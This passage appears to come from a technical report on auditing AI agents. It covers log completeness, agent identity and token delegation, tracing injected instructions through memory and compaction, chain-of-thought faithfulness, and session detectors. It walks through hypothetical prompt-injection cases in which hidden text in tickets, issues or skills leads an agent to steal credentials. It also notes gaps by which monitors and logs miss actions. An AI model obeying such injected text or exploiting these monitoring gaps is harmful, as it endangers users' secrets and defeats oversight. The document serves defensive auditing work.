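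| Tests, all logged | 3/*n* | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.30% |

A hundred successful tests therefore support only the claim that the log omits less than about 3% of events. If Copilot reads 50,000 files a month for a company's staff, up to 1,500 of those reads could be missing from the log each month without contradicting the test. The team would need 3,000 successful tests to lower the bound to 0.1%. If one event is missing in 100 tests, the bound rises to about 4.7%, but finding out why the event is missing is more useful than the percentage.

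Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody observed in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask first how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects. A log test needs a similar check, because a careless tester can mistake a record of somebody else's action for a record of her own, and each such mistake is counted as a success in the formula.

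#### When the rule fails

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose a log omits every file access that follows one kind of request, and that 5% of employees' requests are of that kind. A tester who always makes the same other kind of request will find a record every time. She will claim an omission rate below 3% after 100 tests and below 0.3% after 1,000, though the true rate is 5%. A random sample of 100 real employee requests would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one of the kind that exposes the omission.

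Even a random sample gives only the average rate at which the log misses requests. That rate can be low when the log always misses one kind of request, and someone who wants to avoid the log could use that kind.

An agent's settings can also create gaps in the logs that a test misses. Agent 365 collects telemetry from Copilot Studio agents, separately from the audit log. According to *Observability integration for Copilot Studio*, a Microsoft page from May 2026, this telemetry leaves out sessions where the user hasn't signed in, agents that serve several organisations, and agents with names longer than 42 characters. A tester would probably give her agent a short name, such as "Logging test", and all its sessions could appear. The company's "Customer Refunds and Complaints Assistant (Europe)" would send no telemetry because its name has 50 characters, and more tests of the first agent would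 not reveal this.

#### Choosing what to vary

Running five tests under each of 20 different conditions is usually better than running 100 tests under one. For a Copilot Studio agent, the conditions could include each channel, each type of licence, signed-in and anonymous users, and short and long names. For requests to Copilot, the team could vary the wording, language, file type and storage location. Real requests, with confidential details removed, are a good source of wording that a tester wouldn't think of.

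*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, notes that researchers can apply the 3/*n* rule to each subgroup separately. For groups as small as five, the exact formula is better, and it gives an upper bound of 45%. Five tests are still plenty to find a setting that always suppresses an event, and they have a 97% chance of revealing a fault that drops half of the events. To have a 95% chance of catching a fault that drops one event in ten, the team needs 29 tests under the same condition. Running that many makes sense for the few events that matter most, such as a change to an agent's authentication.

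Testers should also spread the tests over time. A hundred actions on one afternoon all go through the same version of the product, and possibly the same servers, so they are not independent. Datadog's October retest was correct when it was run but was out of date within a month. Running five tests each working day for four weeks takes about as much work as running 100 in an afternoon, and is much more likely to catch an intermittent fault.

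## Identifying who acted and with whose authority

A complete log can still attribute an action to the wrong party. If an engineer's agent closes a ticket by mistake, the ticket service may record the engineer, the agent, the colleague who built the agent, or an account that the whole company shares. The entry depends on which credential the agent presented, such as a password, a key or an access token. Access tokens are digital passes that a login service issues, usually valid for minutes or hours. They are unrelated to the tokens of text that a model processes.

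### How an agent gets access, and whom the log names

| How the agent gets access | Actor in the service's log | What the log leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own login | The user | The agent |
| A delegated token | The user and the agent, if the service records both | Nothing, if it does |
| A service account, or an identity of the agent's own | The account or the agent | Whoever asked for the work |
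| A user account created for the agent | What looks like another employee | That the employee is an agent, and who asked |
| The login of the person who built the agent | The builder | The agent and the person using it |
| A shared organisational identity | The organisation's account | The person who asked |
| No login by the person using the agent | Often no entry for the conversation | That person's identity |

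When a coding agent uses the keys and saved logins on an engineer's laptop, outside services can't distinguish it from her. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a 2020 internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls this kind of access "impersonation".

Microsoft 365 avoids the problem for files that Copilot reads. Korman notes in the Pistachio article that these reads appear as CopilotInteraction records, not as the FileAccessed events that SharePoint logs when users open files themselves. Korman thinks this is correct, and it does keep the two kinds of access apart. But an analyst who wants to know everyone who saw a salary file has to search for both events, because a search for FileAccessed alone will miss an employee who had Copilot summarise the file.

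A Copilot Studio agent can also run with the credentials of the person who built it, whom Microsoft calls the maker. *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) describes an employee who has no access to a sensitive resource but is allowed to use an agent that reaches it with the maker's credentials. The resource's log would then show the maker's name, even if the maker was away at the time. Each setting can look reasonable to the administrator who reviews it, even though the combination gives the employee a way to reach the resource. Shamir's company sells a tool for finding such combinations, but the risk exists with or without the tool.

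Claude Tag lets people give Claude work by tagging it in a Slack channel. Claude acts there under the organisation's shared identity, not a member's, so Anthropic warns customers in its undated telemetry reference not to rely on the user fields to identify who tagged it. An optional setting marks the metrics from these sessions as "claude-in-slack", and analysts can use a session identifier to find the transcript. To identify the person, they would probably have to match the session to a message in the Slack channel.

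Datadog found that anonymous use of a Copilot Studio agent leaves no CopilotInteraction event. If the agent also uses the credentials of the employee who made it, an anonymous user's question can lead to a file access under that employee's name. The file access might be the only trace in the company's logs, and it would point to the wrong person. App Insights might hold the conversation, unless someone who can edit the agent has turned App Insights off.

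### Delegation, step by step

Delegation lets an agent use some of a person's rights while keeping its own name. RFC 8693 defines a way to do this by exchanging tokens. For the engineer's ticket, it could work as follows:

1. The engineer signs in, and the agent program receives a token that identifies her. The standard calls this the subject token.
2. The agent gets a token that identifies itself, called the actor token.
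3. The agent sends both tokens to the authorization server, which issues tokens for the company. It also names the service it wants to reach and the scope, meaning the kind of access it wants.
4. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for the engineer. Her token can include a may_act field that names the agents allowed to do so.
5. The server issues a new token, and the agent presents it to the ticket service.

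The contents of the new token could look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://tickets.example.com",
  "sub": "engineer@example.com",
  "scope": "tickets.read",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent" }
}
```

The iss field names the server that issued the token, and aud names the service that should accept it. The outer sub field names the engineer whose rights the agent is using. The act field, short for actor, names the agent.

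The ticket service now receives both names, but it may not log both. If it logs only the outer sub, the entry looks as though the engineer fetched the ticket herself. If it logs only the actor, and 200 employees use the same agent, the analyst can't tell from the entry which of them the agent was acting for. A team that runs its own services can fix this by logging both fields. With a service it has bought, the team has to make a test request and check which fields appear in the log entry.

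The agent's name may also be missing from the token. The actor token is optional, and without one the exchange can only produce impersonation. Even with both tokens, the authorization server decides whether to issue a token that names both parties. In the standard's first worked example, a front-end service exchanges a user's token for one that it can use with a back-end service. The decoded new token contains the user's address but no act field to name the front-end service.

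The engineer's name in the token doesn't prove that she was present. Jones and colleagues describe the token exchange as a one-time event that doesn't closely link the new token to the old one. The server can also issue a refresh token, which lets the agent continue after she has left.

### Agent identities in Microsoft Entra

Entra is Microsoft's service for managing accounts and logins. Its Agent ID feature gives an agent an identity separate from those of employees and ordinary software. Each agent identity comes from a blueprint, a template that several agents can share. An agent that needs a mailbox or a place in Teams can also have a user account.

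Entra's logs include an agentType field for these identities. According to an undated Microsoft page, security teams can filter the sign-in logs by agent type, and a blueprint identifier links each agent to its template. Agent sign-ins can appear in any of Entra's four sign-in logs, so a team that collects only the log of interactive user sign-ins would miss most or all agent activity recorded there.

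Graeber's three-post series *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID* includes the raw records of three tests from May 2026.

| Test | Record of the action | What the sign-in log added |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sends an email for a user | Exchange names both the user and the agent | The agent's display name and its permissions |
| Agent posts in Teams from its own user account | Teams names "MrRoboto4", with no sign that it is an agent | The account belongs to an agent, whose identifier it gives |
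| Agent working alone adds a secret to a blueprint | Entra's audit log names "Agent001" but labels it notAgentic | Agent001 is an agent, with its blueprint's identifier |

The email record is close to ideal because a single entry shows that the agent acted for a particular user. The Teams record is much worse because it gives MrRoboto4 the same user type as the employee who reported the message, although the Teams window showed her colleague's message as coming from an agent. An analyst would have to follow the token's identifier to the sign-in log to learn that an agent was involved.

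In the blueprint test, the audit log wrongly labeled the agent's action notAgentic. Microsoft tells administrators to search for any other agentType value, which would have missed this action. Graeber suggests that the feature, then in preview, was unfinished, and recommends looking up the account's type in the directory. Microsoft may have corrected the label since May, but a team should test this before writing an alert that depends on it.

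Microsoft doesn't explicitly log whether an agent acted alone or for a user. The sign-ins for the email and the blueprint change had the same values, agenticAppInstance for the agent and notAgentic for the subject. But the email sign-in appeared in the log of non-interactive user sign-ins, while the blueprint sign-in appeared in the log for service principals, the accounts that software uses. A rule that checks the two values but not the log would confuse an agent acting alone with one acting for a user.

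#### An agent's name is not proof that the agent acted

Graeber sent the Teams message with a PowerShell script that he published. The script signs in with the blueprint's secret, obtains a token for the agent's user account and posts a fixed sentence. No AI model triggered the message, but every record attributes it to the agent or its account.

The logs therefore identify the credential used, and an attacker who steals an agent's credential will appear under the agent's name. Blueprints make such a theft more serious, because whoever has a blueprint's secret can sign in as any of the agents that share it. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) reports that a tester could add credentials only to the blueprint and not to an individual agent identity. An analyst who suspects a theft can compare the sign-in's network address and program with those the agent normally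 uses. In all three of Graeber's tests, the program was PowerShell on a Mac, which would be odd for an agent that normally runs on a server.

#### What adoption requires

Agent identities help only after a company has done some work:

- The agent has to use one. When Microsoft announced the new sign-in event in 2025, it covered agents from Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry, with other Microsoft and third-party agents to follow. A coding agent that borrows the engineer's login gains nothing.
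- An administrator has to send the right logs to the SIEM. The service principal log is a separate category that somebody has to select.
- The team has to update its rules. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing alerts and dashboards don't recognise the new agentType values.
- Scripts that read audit records through Microsoft Graph need an extra request header, `Prefer: include-unknown-enum-members`, to receive two of the values. One of them is agentIDuser, which marks an agent's user account.

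Other vendors have added narrower labels, such as GitHub's mark for agents and Google's identifier for Workspace Studio flows. Vendors share no common format, so a team has to translate each vendor's fields before searching for one agent across several services. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, April 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent agents and other delegated actors in several kinds of token. It is an individual draft that vendors have no obligation to adopt.

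### Agents that start other agents

Suppose the engineer asks a planning agent to prepare a report, and the planning agent starts a research agent to fetch the ticket. RFC 8693 can express this by placing one act field inside another:

```json
{
  "aud": "https://tickets.example.com",
  "sub": "engineer@example.com",
  "scope": "tickets.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "research-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "planning-agent" }
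  }
}
```

The outer act field identifies the agent making the request, and the inner one identifies the agent before it. An agent that exchanges its own token twice may appear twice, so there can be more levels than agents.

The standard treats earlier actors as "informational only" and forbids the ticket service to consider the planning agent when it decides whether to allow the request. This rule is reasonable for access control, but a developer could easily conclude from it that the service doesn't need to keep the inner field. An investigator needs that field because the problem may have started with the planning agent.

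The chain can also be incomplete by the time it reaches the service. RFC 8693 leaves open how each server should preserve and check the earlier names, according to *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026). Their June draft defines six ways of handling the chain. Some disclose only part of it, so even a service that adopts the draft might not learn every agent's name. There are good privacy reasons to withhold names when the service belongs to another company, but an investigator would then need the authorization server's log to find them.

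Shamir describes an agent that starts a flow (an automated sequence of steps) in Microsoft's Power Automate. That flow starts a child flow, which uses its own stored connections to reach another service. The original user may play no part in the decision to allow that final access. The service could only log the identity behind the connection, because it never received the user's.

Claude Code can add a trace identifier to its requests to MCP servers over HTTP. A company that runs such a server can log the identifier and use it to match a request to the agent or subagent that made it. With a custom gateway, Claude Code omits the identifier unless someone sets CLAUDE_CODE_PROPAGATE_TRACEPARENT. The identifier shows which step led to a request, but it isn't a credential and doesn't show that anyone authorised the step.

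### What the credential permitted and what the user asked for

In Graeber's email test, the agent sent a message with the subject "Here is your invoice" to an outside address. The agent's token had eight scopes, including Mail.Send, which allowed it to send mail as the user. The agent could do only what both its own permissions and the user's allowed. An analyst can establish from these records that the agent had permission to send the email, but not whether the user wanted it sent. The records would look the same if a hidden instruction had caused the agent to send it.

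Consent records are just as limited. About 21 minutes before the email, Entra logged that the user had agreed to let agents from this blueprint act for him. The entry shows who gave consent and when, but the consent covers a kind of access, not a specific task. The consent type is AllPrincipals, which Microsoft uses for consent on behalf of everyone in the organisation, so an agent could later act in another employee's name without her ever having seen the consent screen.

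Tokens usually permit more than a task requires. Jones and colleagues explain that a request for several scopes at several services asks for every scope at every service. A token with read and write access to both the ticket service and the company wiki therefore permits four kinds of access, even though the engineer only asked for a summary of one ticket.

A rule that blocks an agent in Conditional Access, Entra's system of rules for sign-ins, doesn't prove that the agent couldn't act on an employee's behalf. When an agent acts for a user, Conditional Access evaluates the user. Selecting an agent identity in a rule doesn't cover these cases, according to Entra Diff, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation.

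Token, sign-in and consent logs from the time of the action can show whether the agent had permission to take it. To find out what the user asked for, an analyst needs the prompt, and may still have to interpret it. If an engineer wrote "sort out the duplicate tickets" and the agent deleted six of them, the tickets.write scope would show whether the agent was allowed to delete tickets, but the engineer may have expected it to merge them.

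A record of approval is better evidence of what the user wanted than a scope is, because it concerns a single action. Claude Code's tool_decision event can provide such a record, though the engineer may have approved the command without reading it.

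## Tracing what led the agent to act

An analyst can know who asked for the work, which permission the agent used and every tool it called, but still not know why it took an action. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical developer who asks an agent to summarise recent GitHub issues, one of which contains hidden instructions. The agent reads the developer's Amazon cloud credentials and sends them out through an HTTP tool. Nobody notices for days because each tool call looks normal. The log records every call but doesn't link the text of the issue to the credential read or the web request.

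### Where the deciding text can come from

An agent program sends the model text, called the context, with each request. The model's next tool call depends on that text, which can have several authors. The table shows how this applies to the engineer who asked for a ticket summary.

| Source | Example | Where an analyst might find it |
|---|---|---|
| User | "Summarise ticket BUILD-412" | Prompt log or transcript |
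| Retrieved document | A wiki page about login failures | The wiki, if nobody has edited the page |
| Tool result | The text of the ticket | Traces with tool content, or a gateway |
| Stored memory | A note from last week about a "login diagnostic" | The memory store, and the session that wrote the note |
| Another agent | A research agent's summary of the ticket | The other agent's session |
| System prompt and other setup text | The company's standing instructions, or the description of an MCP tool | Saved copies of the configuration |

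Tool descriptions belong on the list because the model reads them before it calls a tool. Chen and colleagues note that an attacker can put instructions in a description or other details that an MCP server supplies.

A gateway that saves whole requests captures all six sources. But if the context contains another agent's summary of the ticket, the request doesn't show who wrote the sentence that a particular claim in the summary came from.

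Even a full copy of the request can occasionally omit the cause of an agent's action. To save time, a model server keeps a KV cache, which stores its calculations for text it has already processed. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a test of seven families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Calculations left over from an abandoned step changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although that step's text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly on servers that keep a session's state between turns, so most investigations don't need to start with the cache.

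### Fields that link an argument to its source

For an agent, provenance has to cover where each piece of text came from, how software rewrote it, and which actions it influenced. To trace an argument, such as the file path in a command, an analyst would need these fields:

1. an identifier and a hash for each piece of text in the context (a hash is a short code computed from the text, which changes if the text does)
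2. the origin of each piece, including the tool call that returned it, its author and the time
3. a trust label, which the agent program assigns
4. for each summary or memory, the identifiers of the pieces that went into it
5. for each tool call, the arguments and the identifiers of the pieces that they came from
6. the permission and any approval in force
7. a pointer to the full text, in a store with restricted access

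The fifth field is the hardest to fill in because the program can record which pieces were in the context, but not which of them the model used. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, propose recording everything an agent retrieves, the inputs to each summary and the version of the summariser. An investigator could then reconstruct what information was available to the agent at a given moment. If the agent had read 40 files and a ticket by then, she would still have 41 candidates for what led it to act.

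An analyst can often narrow down the possible sources of a tool call's argument by searching the earlier text for unusual strings from it. The usual path of an SSH key is a poor choice because the model could have learned it in training. A script name such as `login-diag-7.sh` would be much better evidence if it appeared in a ticket the agent read and nowhere else. The search fails if the model composed the argument itself or decoded it from text that looks different.

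### A proposed audit entry for the ticket

Chen and colleagues include a sample audit entry for one tool call, in which an agent reads a project's configuration file. The right-hand column below adapts the entry to the script in the malicious version of the engineer's case, using invented values. A capability token is a short-lived permission for particular operations.

| Part of the entry | What it records | The engineer's case |
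|---|---|---|
| Session | User, session, model and agent version | The engineer and her coding agent |
| Plan | The step, its description, the number of changes since the user approved the plan, and a hash of the user's intent | "Run login diagnostic", one change |
| Tool call | Server, tool and arguments | Bash and the full command |
| Capability token | Whether the action was in scope, and the time left | In scope, 40 minutes left |
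| Data flow | Labels on the input and output, and the step that receives the output | Input from the ticket service |
| Policy decision | Policy, version, and the decision to allow or deny | Allowed |
| Outcome | Success, size and hash of the output | Succeeded, 210 bytes |

This is far more useful than the EDR record. The analyst can see that the plan changed after the engineer approved it and that text from the ticket service fed into the command. However, both would also be true in the benign case, where a colleague's question led the agent to compute a fingerprint. The label would distinguish the two cases only if it identified who wrote the text, so a ticket with comments from five people would need five labels.

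The plan description may also be misleading. In most agents the model probably writes it, so an agent following a hidden instruction could describe the theft as a routine login check.

The sample entry records the user's intent and the tool's output only as hashes. Chen and colleagues recommend hashes in place of raw content for privacy, although their own sample also includes the tool's arguments in plain text. If somebody kept a copy of the ticket, the analyst can use the hash to confirm that it is the version the agent read. If the outsider has since deleted the white text, she can see from the mismatch that the ticket changed, but not what it used to contain. A team that wants to find causes therefore has to keep the text somewhere.

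### When the cause is in an earlier session

A hidden instruction can take effect some time after the agent reads it. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the injected instructions to its memory and recalled them later on other websites. In the engineer's case, the agent could save "run the login diagnostic whenever a login fails" on Monday and steal the key on Friday. Friday's transcript would contain the memory but not the ticket it came from.

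Chen and colleagues also give a sample record for a stored memory. It includes the session, the plan step and the tool call that produced the memory, along with a trust label, an expiry date and a digital signature. An analyst could use those fields to trace Friday's theft back to Monday's ticket.

The sample also shows how a label can be wrong. The memory that the user prefers a certain testing tool is labeled "user-preference:trusted", but its listed source is a file the agent read. Anyone able to edit that file could have written the sentence. The signature would help reveal a later change to the memory, but it wouldn't make the original claim true.

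Software can also lose the origin of an agent's memories when it merges or shortens them. The note "an outside sender says the diagnostic is required" might become "the diagnostic is required". Shah and Kathrotia report that in a benchmark this loss, called authority collapse, occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Storing a label for the source's authority with each memory eliminated the unauthorised actions that the loss had caused.

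An agent can also act because text is missing from its context. Long sessions outgrow the context, so many agents replace older turns with a summary, a step called compaction. In another benchmark that Shah and Kathrotia cite, compaction kept on average only 17% of the users' constraints. If the engineer had written "don't open my private keys" and a summary dropped that sentence before the agent opened them, an analyst who read only the prompts and tool calls would conclude that the agent had ignored her, when the model no longer had the instruction.

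Retention periods can break these links. Chen and colleagues' sample memory lasts a year, but Claude Code deletes its local transcripts after 30 days by default. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the source text for as long as any memory made from it exists. If a company's deletion rules require it to delete the text sooner, it should delete the memory too.

### Gaps in existing telemetry

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, catalogue 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together. They wrote it in response to a request for information from NIST. Several entries concern records that fail to explain an action:

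| Gap | What the analyst sees | What she can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of parameters | A call to delete the table `audit_logs` | Where the agent got the table's name |
| Unverified restoration | The state after an agent resumes from a checkpoint | Whether someone altered the state before the agent saved it |
| Changes to memory | Snapshots of a shared memory | Which agent made a change, and whether it was legitimate |
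| Delegated work | A worker agent's tool calls | Which user request led to them |
| Shortened reasoning | A tool choice with its explanation cut off | The reason the agent gave |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state, from which the agent can resume after a fault. If the agent saves a checkpoint just after reading a hidden instruction, restoring that checkpoint also restores the instruction. An administrator may believe the agent is now clean, and the log will record a successful recovery.

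The catalogue works best as a checklist. Nguyen and colleagues used generative AI to produce about 1,700 candidate threats, which an expert then reviewed. They did not measure how often products have these gaps, and some entries describe particular frameworks, which may have changed since. A single agent's log can omit where a parameter came from just as easily as a multi-agent system's log can, though Nguyen and colleagues present the gaps as problems of multi-agent systems.

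### Recording each transfer of text

Shah and Kathrotia propose adding records at the points where software moves or rewrites an agent's information. They call this state-transfer auditing, and it covers eight kinds of transfer:

- **Observation:** a tool result or web page enters the context.
- **Context assembly:** the program loads rule files, tool descriptions and memories.
- **Compaction:** a summary replaces older turns.
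- **Memory write:** the agent saves something for later.
- **Consolidation:** software merges or updates memories.
- **Action:** the agent changes something outside itself.
- **Rollback:** the program restores an earlier state.
- **Delegation:** one agent passes work to another.

The program that runs the agent writes each record, because the model's output may misstate what it read. Each record includes a hash of the one before it, so editing or deleting a record breaks the chain of hashes. The chain can't reveal an action the program never recorded, and it offers no protection if an attacker controls the program.

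To trace the Friday theft, an analyst would start from the action record and follow its input identifiers to the context assembly, where the program loaded the memory. The analyst would then trace the memory write back to Monday's observation of the ticket.

Shah and Kathrotia built a prototype and tested it on 240 runs, half of them with a deliberate fault. The six kinds of fault, which included injected instructions, lost constraints and incomplete rollbacks, had 20 runs each. The table gives the share of the 120 faulty runs in which each set of records identified the exact step that caused the problem.

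| Records available | Correct step found |
|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry records of the agent's main operations | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, with checks that need no AI model | 91.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% |
| Full records without the links between pieces of text | 48.3% |

The last row is the best evidence here for provenance, because removing only the provenance links halved the success rate. The gap between 16.7% and 98.3% is less informative, because Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults and the prototype records the fields those faults affect. The tool log succeeded in 20 of the 120 runs, the same as the number of runs for one kind of fault, so it may have found every case of that kind and none of the others. If so, a different mix of faults would give very different percentages.

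The records are small, averaging 524 bytes each. Two records per tool call would add about 0.13 GB a day across the 1,000 machines in the earlier storage estimate, plus the full text that the records point to. Most of the checks take a few hundredths of a millisecond. But checking whether a summary's paraphrase preserves a constraint requires another model call, and an attacker could try to mislead that model too.

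| Proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Shah and Kathrotia's transfer records | Prototype, tested on controlled faults but not on live production work |
| Chen and colleagues' audit entry and memory record | Design, which they call illustrative and not validated in production |
| Sharma and Shah's records of retrieval and summaries | Design for a wider system |
| Nguyen and colleagues' list of gaps | Expert-reviewed catalogue, without measurements |

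A company can add transfer records to agents it builds, but it usually can't change how a commercial product compacts a conversation or manages its memory. Shah and Kathrotia suggest recording actions and approvals first, then the origin of each input. For a commercial product, the closest equivalent is telemetry with tool details, plus tool output on the riskiest machines.

### A flag compared with the injected text

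An injection flag such as Microsoft's XPIADetected doesn't include the text that triggered it. A training handout that quotes an attack might trigger such a detector, though nobody meant to attack anything.

An analyst who has the text can compare the instruction with what the agent did next. If the ticket contains an order to run a diagnostic and attach the result, and the agent does both a few seconds later, she has strong evidence that the ticket prompted those actions. If the agent only summarised the ticket, she has evidence only of an attempted attack. She can also search other sessions for the same wording and may find other employees whose agents read it.

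The text can contain false claims about its own origin, as when an attacker adds "Source: internal security team, verified" to a ticket. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study in which one planted line caused a simple provenance check to miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each result to the tool call that produced it prevented this. An analyst should likewise take the author's name from the ticket service's records, not from the ticket's text.

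### The agent's written reasoning

Many models write out a line of reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. It can look like the missing explanation, but companies often can't see it in full:

- **In full:** A company that runs an open-weight model itself can keep all the reasoning text that the model writes.
- **In summary:** In 2025, the developer interfaces of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally returned summaries of their newer models' reasoning.
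- **Not at all:** Claude Code's telemetry removes extended thinking even from raw requests and responses, and Microsoft's Copilot audit log contains no conversation text of any kind.

OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub say their exports contain prompts, responses and tool calls, so a team should open a test session to check whether the exports also include any reasoning.

#### Whether the reasoning reflects the cause

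To test whether a model's stated reasoning shows what influenced its answer, researchers often add a hint to a question. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. In a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and others, reasoning models often disclosed a hint in fewer than 20% of the cases where they used it. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), that study concluded that monitoring a model's reasoning can flag undesired behaviour but can't rule it out.

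*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites several 2025 studies in which reasoning models were more faithful than models not trained to reason, though far from perfect. However, *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that one such study, of three reasoning models, used only one type of hint and one set of questions.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested conditions closer to an agent's in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 open-weight models clues about a user's views, placing identical text either in the user's message or in a tool result. In one scenario, a county board was voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the clues could come from sources such as the user's emails. The researchers then checked whether the answer followed the user's views and whether the reasoning included an explicit decision to do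 so.

The cue-following rate (CFR) is the share of answers that follow the clue. The verbalised commitment rate (VCR) is the share of those answers in which the decision to follow it is stated in the reasoning. The share of all answers that follow the clue without stating that decision is therefore CFR × (1 − VCR). If half the answers follow the clue and the decision is stated in 40% of those, the result is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30% of all answers.

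All 15 models stated the decision less often when the clue came from a tool. VCR differed by 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and by up to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, with the other models in between. Every model also followed clues without saying so more often when they came from a tool. Telling a model that someone would monitor its reasoning changed this second gap by at most 7 points. A second AI judge gave a higher VCR for every model but confirmed the main findings.

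This matters for security because a hidden instruction usually reaches an agent through a tool. But Gema and colleagues tested preferences rather than commands, and they wrote the tool call into the conversation themselves. To obey an injected command, a model has to take a new action, and it may be more likely to mention that action than a change in the slant of its answer.

A model's visible reasoning may also justify a choice it has already made. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) raises this possibility. It uses probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect decisions to call a tool. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability, meaning that people can learn less about a model's behaviour from its reasoning.

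#### How an analyst can use it

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that audits based on a model's reasoning are unsound if the reasoning doesn't reflect the model's actual computation. This is a good reason not to rely on reasoning alone, but it can still provide leads because an analyst can check many of the statements in it. If the reasoning contains "the ticket asks me to run a diagnostic", she can open the ticket and look for the request. But she learns almost nothing about whether the ticket influenced the agent if the reasoning never mentions it.

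An agent's reasoning can also help investigators when it conflicts with the agent's action. *Mind the GAP* (2026) proposes an exploratory signal for cases where a model mentions a risk in its reasoning but makes the forbidden tool call anyway. The method works only where the reasoning is visible, and it searches for fixed word patterns, so it misses other phrasing. A match suggests that the agent had information about the danger and that the safeguards failed to stop the call.

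### Whether a log can show intent

In its February draft, NIST asked how agents could log their intent, and Chen and colleagues' sample log entry has a field called `user_intent_hash`. Despite the name, such a field can't record intent. At best, an analyst can match the hash to the instruction the user typed.

In the engineer's case, the records could contain three useful things:

- The ticket has an instruction to run a diagnostic and attach its output.
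- The agent's plan or reasoning gives the diagnostic as the reason for the command.
- The command uploads a private key, although the engineer asked only for a summary.

Together they are strong evidence that the ticket caused the upload, but this is still the analyst's inference. That inference would be stronger if the agent had never opened the key in similar sessions without the ticket.

The analyst also has to infer the outsider's purpose. White text that asks for a private key is very hard to explain innocently, but the sender could be a tester the company hired. The agent's log wouldn't show this, so the analyst would have to ask whoever arranges such tests.

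The same records don't prove the engineer innocent either. She could have sent the email herself from an outside address and then asked for an innocent-looking summary, so that the agent would appear to have been tricked. Her prompt, the ticket and the tool calls would be the same in both cases. To tell the difference, the analyst would need information from outside the agent's records, such as who controlled the sender's email account.

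## Deciding which sessions need an analyst

An analyst can take an hour to trace one action back to its cause, and a large company's agents may run thousands of sessions a day, so software has to choose which sessions the analyst reads. It can choose them by what the agent did to the machine or by the text the agent read and produced. Researchers have tested both approaches, but on different attacks.

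### Fixed rules on system calls

A program makes a system call when it asks the operating system to do something, such as open a file or connect to another computer. AgentSpy, the system built by Bühler and colleagues, runs an agent in a disposable virtual machine and records these calls from outside the agent, including the calls of every script it starts. It then applies four classes of rule, which cover:

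- reading credentials and secrets
- changing or deleting files outside the agent's workspace
- running programs from untrusted locations, or gaining privileges
- connecting to hosts that aren't on the task's allow list

A single call can raise an alert. For example, the rule on private keys raises one when any process opens a file other than a public key in a .ssh folder. The alert includes the process's name, command line and working directory. The rules don't use an AI model, so the same calls always produce the same alerts.

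Bühler and colleagues tested the rules on five attacks: data theft, data destruction, denial of service, malware and a backdoor. Each attack came in a skill, which is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. In 25 runs, the skill included an instruction to run a malicious script. For another 25, the researchers removed that instruction but left any malicious script in the folder.

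The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the first 25 runs, and AgentSpy raised an alert in 14 of those 18. It raised none in the 32 runs where no attack took place. All four missed attacks used the backdoor, whose script added a malicious server to a local Git repository's settings as a place to send code. No rule applied because the change stayed inside the workspace and the agent never sent anything to the server. A custom rule could flag every new server in Git's settings, but developers also add servers for legitimate reasons.

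A false-alarm rate of about 9% could still produce thirty-two runs without a false alarm, and these runs came from only five tasks. Ordinary work can also break such rules. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system-call rules flagged 74 of 1,590 benign runs, 17 of them because commands such as a recursive text search had opened secret files.

Bühler and colleagues designed the security rules mainly for checking a skill before a company adopts it. A company could apply similar rules to daily monitoring on its own machines with Falco, the open-source monitor that AgentSpy uses. The researchers found no significant slowdown, but with ten runs per condition they could have detected only a large one. Such monitoring also depends on an intact operating system. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which describes another system for tracking agents' processes and files, assumes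 that the attacker does not control the Linux kernel.

In the engineer's ticket example, the private-key rule would raise an alert whether the session was benign or malicious. The network rule would not raise an alert in either case if the company had put its ticket service on the allow list. The analyst would know which session to read, but she would still need the text of the ticket and the script.

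### How Uber's detector reads a session

Uber's system, Agentic AI Detection and Response (ADR), starts with that text. A sensor on each laptop reads the session files that agents such as Claude Code and Cursor leave on disk. Uber's *ADR Sensor*, the page for the released version, also lists Codex and several other tools. The sensor reconstructs the prompts, reasoning and tool calls with their results. It adds the machine's MCP server settings and installed packages, which show what the agent could use.

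The sensor runs once an hour and takes about 0.18 seconds each time, according to Li and colleagues. An attack can therefore be an hour old before the detector receives any record of it. The detector then works in two stages:
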